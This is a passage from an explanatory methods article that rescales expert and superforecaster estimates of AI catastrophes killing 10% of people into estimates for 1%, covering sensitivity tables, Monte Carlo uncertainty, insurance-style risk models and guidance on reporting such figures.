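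The economists' weights also give a more plausible reading of the 2050 forecasts than LEAP's vote shares did. Under the vote shares, the panel's 2% implied that moderate progress was hardly more dangerous than slow progress. If rapid progress instead gets the economists' 14%, the same 2% implies a risk of 1.9% in the moderate scenario, about twice the risk in the slow one. But the economists didn't make the catastrophe forecasts, so some of this agreement could be luck.

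A reader who disagrees with step 5 can find another factor in the table. The results come from the rounded starting forecasts.

| Deadline and starting forecast | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3.4 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, slow | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| 2030, weighted | 0.30% | 0.60% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2030, rapid | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2035, slow | 0.31% | 0.62% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
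| 2035, weighted | 0.77% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| 2035, rapid | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 18% |

LEAP forecasts a 62% chance of an AI event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, which is a rough ceiling on the chance that AI kills 1% of people by then. Multiplying that 62% by the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for when the first such event would happen, if one does, gives ceilings of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

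Every number in the table is below these ceilings, but the 18% in the last row is uncomfortably close. It would mean that more than half of the futures with a 50-death AI disaster by 2035 also have one that kills 83 million people. Rapid progress would also raise the 31%, so the comparison doesn't rule out the 18%, but using a factor of 10 in that row needs a very good argument. The central estimate of 2.3% implies that about one in 13 of the futures with a 50-death disaster also has the larger one, which is still a lot.

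### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the central estimate of 0.90% by 2030 and changes a single input in each row.

| Input | Values compared | Chance of a 1% catastrophe by 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Slow, rapid | 0.24% to 3.0% | 12-fold |
| Source of the 10% forecast | LEAP superforecasters (0.1%), AI models (0.47%) | 0.30% to 1.4% | 4.7-fold |
| All-or-nothing share (w) | 1, 0 | 0.30% to 1.2% | 4.0-fold |
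| Tail exponent (α) | 0.35, 0.85 | 0.55% to 1.5% | 2.8-fold |
| Weight on rapid progress | 5%, 30% | 0.69% to 1.3% | 1.9-fold |
| Whether the 10% includes ordinary deaths | Yes, no | 0.70% to 0.90% | 1.3-fold |
| Hazards or straight multiplication | Either | 0.90% | Under 1% |

If α and w change together, so that m goes from 1 to 5, the result changes 5-fold. That is less than half the effect of moving from slow to rapid progress.

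But the 12-fold difference is between two possible scenarios, and someone who doesn't know which one will happen should use the weighted forecast. Their uncertainty about the weights changes the answer by only a factor of 1.9. Whose forecast they trust and how they choose m matter more. The 12-fold difference becomes useful as 2030 approaches and it gets clearer which scenario fits.

Forecasts of AI's effect on society have risen, which is some reason to try a higher weight on rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Doubling the weight on rapid progress to 28% only raises the central estimate from 0.90% to about 1.2%.

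AI models' forecasts also depend on the pace of progress. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had each of its four models predict the best score on an index of AI capabilities six months later. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This is far less than the factor of 12 between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, but those scenarios also differ by much more than six months of faster progress.

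For later dates, the ranking no longer holds.

| Deadline | Slow to rapid progress, m = 3 | Change | m from 1 to 5, weighted forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.24% to 3.0% | 12-fold | 0.30% to 1.5% | 5.0-fold |
| 2035 | 0.93% to 5.9% | 6.3-fold | 0.77% to 3.8% | 4.9-fold |
| 2050 | 3.0% to 14% | 4.8-fold | 2.1% to 10% | 4.8-fold |
| 2100 | 5.9% to 27% | 4.6-fold | 4.3% to 20% | 4.6-fold |

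The experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe 12.5 times as likely by 2030 but only five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. That makes sense because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. If progress is slow until then, people still have decades to build the same dangerous systems.

The estimate for 2035 has another weak point because it relies on interpolation. If the accumulated hazard grows by the same percentage every year, instead of by the same amount, the weighted starting forecast falls from 0.77% to 0.49% and the result falls from 2.3% to 1.5%. The choice of interpolation matters about as much as the weight on rapid progress.

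### Uncertainty in the factor

Each estimate so far has used a single value for α and a single value for w. Giving each a distribution reflects the uncertainty better and also changes the average.

Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The multiplier, 10^α, is then either 2.0 or 7.9, which averages 5.0. Using the average α of 0.6 gives a multiplier of only 4.0. The average multiplier is higher whenever α is uncertain, because raising α by a given amount adds more to the multiplier than lowering α by the same amount subtracts. In this example, raising α from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 4, while lowering it to 0.3 subtracts about 2.

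Someone who wants a single probability should use the higher average. They don't know which α is right, so their probability of a 1% catastrophe is the average of the probabilities that each α would give. Uncertainty about the all-or-nothing share, w, doesn't raise the average in this way, because m falls in a straight line as w rises.

For a fuller calculation, let α follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. This puts 90% of the probability between 0.35 and 0.85, a range that includes nearly all the fits to wars, epidemics and disasters. Let the chance that w exceeds x be (1 − x)². The average w is then one third, as before, and w has a 25% chance of exceeding one half and a 4% chance of exceeding 0.8.

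A spreadsheet can do the rest. Each row draws a standard normal number Z and a uniform random number U between 0 and 1, then calculates

α = 0.6 + 0.15 × Z

w = 1 − √U

m = w + (1 − w) × 10^α

With enough rows, the median of m is 2.9, the average is 3.2, and 90% of the values lie between 1.5 and 5.6. Applying that interval to the weighted starting forecasts gives 0.45% to 1.7% by 2030 and 1.2% to 4.2% by 2035.

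The interval depends on the distributions, which are judgments too. A reader who takes the all-or-nothing argument more seriously could make every value of w from 0 to 1 equally likely. The median of m then falls to 2.3 and the interval becomes 1.1 to 5.0. If the reader instead keeps the original distribution for w but doubles the standard deviation of α to 0.3, the average m rises to 3.7.

The starting forecast is uncertain as well. For 2030, the slow and rapid forecasts are about 3.5 times lower and higher than the weighted one, while the interval for m runs from about half its median to twice its median. If we treat both as 90% ranges and the errors as independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right triangle:

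√((ln 3.5)² + (ln 1.9)²) = 1.41, and e^1.41 = 4.1

The full range therefore extends a factor of about 4.1 above and below the central estimate, or 0.2% to 4% by 2030. For 2035, the same method gives a factor of about 3.1, or 0.7% to 7%. Not knowing m hardly widens the 2030 range, because the starting forecast's range was already so wide.

The errors are probably not independent. A high p10 often goes with a low m, which makes the range narrower. But none of this accounts for the possibility that the whole panel is badly wrong about AI.

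### How insurers and AI risk modelers do it

Insurers face a similar problem. They need to know how often disasters happen and how bad each one is, and they usually estimate the two separately. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, to AI. Disasters arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a loss drawn from the same distribution, and the total loss is the sum:

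X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them.

The method used here is a shortcut through the same model. Say AI disasters of all sizes arrive at a rate of r a year, and a share S(x) of them kill at least x. The expected number that kill at least x in t years is r × t × S(x), so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−r × t × S(x))

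The exponent is the hazard. Dividing the hazard at 1% by the hazard at 10% cancels r and t and leaves

m = S(1%) / S(10%)

LEAP's experts have already forecast the hazard at 10%, so we need only the ratio of S at 1% to S at 10%, whereas an insurer would need r and the whole of S. This saves a lot of guessing, but any error in the 10% forecast carries straight over to the answer.

The simple model assumes that one disaster doesn't change the chance of another. This would be false after a catastrophe that killed 83 million people, since governments would react, and a near-total catastrophe would leave no chance of another. At probabilities of a few percent, second catastrophes are too rare for this to matter much.

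Carpenter and colleagues are more worried about S. An analyst can't specify a distribution of losses without some idea of what could go wrong, and nobody may have imagined many of the possible AI disasters. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. This is a fair criticism of estimating α from old wars and plagues.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy based on terrorism insurance. One group would keep writing detailed stories about AI causing harm, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses. In 2024, a US government program gave insurers a similar story about a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive cesium-137, specifying the street corner and wind speed. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation claims.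 Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the federal government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The Atlanta exercise estimates how bad a given event would be, whereas LEAP estimates how likely a given severity is. If underwriters estimated the death toll and likelihood of a hundred AI scenarios, we could add up the probability of death tolls above 1% and above 10%, and calculate m without assuming a power law. The result would depend on which scenarios people had thought of, and they may find it harder to vividly imagine medium-sized disasters than the end of the world.

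*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds a risk estimate from smaller parts. For a given type of attack, it estimates how many people or groups would try it, how often each would try per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and an interval for each. The model first estimates the risk without AI, then how much AI adds.

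They combine the parts with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every input many times and records the results, as the spreadsheet above does. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), samples each expert's distributions separately, following the same principle as rescaling each person's forecast before averaging.

The output is an exceedance probability, such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". A similar model for pandemics could therefore produce both p1 and p10 in a single run. So far, Murray and colleagues have applied the method mostly to cyberattacks, with damage in dollars. For deaths on the scale of 1% of humanity, the result would depend heavily on which curve they fitted to the experts' intervals, because an interval for a typical attack provides little information about the worst ones.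 A thin-tailed curve and a power law could both match the interval and still give very different values of m.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no agreement yet on the best way to model AI risk. One problem it describes is that simpler models treat their inputs as independent, or nearly so. Bayesian networks can avoid this because they show how each variable depends on others, but they need many more estimates from experts.

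The worked estimate has the same weakness because it uses one w for every scenario. Rapid progress would presumably make takeovers a larger share of the danger. If w is 0.1 for slow progress, one third for moderate and 0.6 for rapid, the factors become 3.7, 3.0 and 2.2, and the result for 2030 is

0.39 × 0.29% + 0.47 × 0.84% + 0.14 × 2.2% = 0.82%

instead of 0.90%. So the simpler version does little harm here, at least if the dependence isn't much stronger than this.

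### What to report

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a classic definition of risk with three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A bare "0.9%" gives only the second. Anyone who publishes a rescaled figure should include:

- the source forecast, with the group, the date of the survey, the deadline and any assumption about AI progress
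- every definition that changed, such as the period over which deaths count or what counts as caused by AI
- the factor, where it came from and a range for it
- the result with m = 1, which is what the forecast implies if AI catastrophes are all-or-nothing

The last of these is a lower bound only if the starting forecast is right. It shows how much of the central estimate comes from the forecasters (0.30 percentage points) and how much from the rescaling factor (the other 0.60).

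The date matters because forecasts can change quickly. The AI models' median for a 10% catastrophe by 2050 was 6% on 10 September 2026. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the AI forecasters' figure in October as less than 5%.

All of this fits in a short paragraph:

There is about a 0.9% chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe by the end of 2030 that kills at least 1% of people within five years. This estimate starts from a 0.30% chance of a 10% catastrophe and multiplies the hazard by 3. The 0.30% comes from LEAP experts' forecasts in May and June 2026, with economists' weights on slow, moderate and rapid progress. The factor of 3 assumes a tail exponent of 0.6 and an all-or-nothing share of one third. Factors from 1.5 to 5.6 give chances from 0.45% to 1.7%. If all AI catastrophes are all-or-nothing, the chance stays at 0.30%.

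Two significant figures are enough for the estimate, and one is better for a headline. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a repost of their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they want policymakers to recognize that such probabilities don't come from a validated model or method. Rescaling the forecasts doesn't change that. The arithmetic after step 1 can be correct even if the forecasts in step 1 are guesses, so a report should clearly separate the two.

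### Signs of a faulty result

If both estimates use the same definitions and dates, the chance that AI kills at least 1% of people can't be lower than the chance that it kills at least 10%. When the 1% estimate is lower, the usual cause is that the two numbers came from different groups of people. If the two estimates are equal, the forecaster may expect any AI disaster that kills 1% of people to kill at least 10%, or may have rounded the numbers, so it's worth asking which.

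The estimated chance that AI kills 1% of people also can't be higher than the chance the same panel gives a much smaller death toll, and an estimate just below that limit is suspect too.

A factor above 10 needs a stated reason. Legitimate reasons include a very thin-tailed curve, or a belief that governments would stop most catastrophes after 1% of people had died but before 10% had. With the distributions above, though, m exceeds 10 far less than 1% of the time. A factor near 34 almost certainly comes from using a density exponent by mistake.

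Results above 100% are easy to spot, but the same mistakes can also produce a believable number. These mistakes include multiplying a large probability by m without converting it to a hazard, and adding up overlapping risks, such as those in the Delphi study. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against adding them. Adding the 18 risks that experts put above 10% would give an impossible total of over 180%. Adding only three or four would be just as wrong, but the total would look reasonable.
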